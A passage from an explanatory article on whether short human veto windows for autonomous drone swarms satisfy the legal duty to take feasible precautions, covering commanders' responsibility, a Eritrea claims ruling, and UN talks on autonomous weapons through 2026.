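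Article 57 does not mention a human veto. An attacker who had people confirm a convoy as a target an hour before the strike, and had good reason to think no civilians would join it, might have done everything feasible without a veto countdown.

#### The case that it can't

The article applies to people who plan an attack as well as those who carry it out. Whoever set the countdown to ten seconds was planning the attack, and at that point a countdown of sixty seconds was practicable. On this reading, the length of the countdown is itself a precaution that a lawyer has to assess, so a short countdown can't excuse leaving out another precaution. This is close to the test for an imposed limit, but it applies to the commander instead of the operator.

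States can be liable for earlier decisions of this kind. In 2004 a claims commission held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions when its aircraft dropped cluster bombs near a school in the Ethiopian town of Mekele in 1998. The commission reached this conclusion even though it recognized that the pilots and the people who had programmed the aircraft were very inexperienced, and that the confusion of the day might explain the error.

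The duty to stop an attack supports the same conclusion. It applies when an error "becomes apparent", which can happen only if someone has time to notice it. If an army cuts the time for review until nobody can notice an error, it hasn't broken the rule in any single strike, because no error became apparent. But the rule then has no effect, and lawyers usually resist interpretations that lead to that result.

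#### Where this leaves a ten-second window

It seems better to apply the stricter reading to the commander and the more lenient one to the operator. An operator who had ten seconds and used them has a good defense, but the commander has to explain why the operator had only ten seconds.

The explanation can be adequate, because feasibility takes military disadvantages into account. A commander could plausibly call a one-minute wait impracticable against vehicles that stop only briefly, since most would leave before the minute was up. Against trucks parked for the night, the commander would struggle to find a military reason to refuse the wait unless the drones were in danger.

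The law gives no figure for an acceptable loss, and courts rarely examine decisions of this sort.

### The UN talks

States could write a time limit into a treaty, but their expert group on autonomous weapons works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Since 2023, the group's task has been to draft elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be binding.

That year the group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of targets such a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. A limit on duration doesn't affect how long a person has to object. A swarm that may search for only thirty minutes can still give its operator ten seconds to object to each strike. A limit on scale could help more by capping how many strikes one operator faces at once, but the group's wording doesn't call for such a cap.

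Supervision was still in dispute in March 2026. The American alternative to "human control" was "good faith human judgement and care", which fits easily with Directive 3000.09 because a commander can show both before launch. "Control" would give critics stronger grounds to object to a veto window too short to use, but the term would need a definition before it ruled out any particular number of seconds.

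Existing air defenses complicate any rule. An agreement that covered only emerging technologies, as the American position of 2016 would suggest, could restrict swarms without affecting Phalanx. The old weapons would then be poor precedents for the new ones, because states would have agreed to treat them separately. If the agreement covered every weapon that selects and engages targets, a rule strict enough for swarms would need an exception for ship guns, and negotiators would have to list conditions much like those in the Pentagon's exemption.

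Outside the talks, the United States has promoted a nonbinding political declaration on military AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. One of its measures is that militaries should be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, but it again sets no minimum time for doing so.

On November 21, 2026, states meeting in Geneva agreed on a two-year mandate for the talks. The mandate sets what diplomats work on and doesn't bind any military in the meantime. If the Pentagon keeps to its schedule, its Autonomous Warfare Command will be running before the mandate ends.
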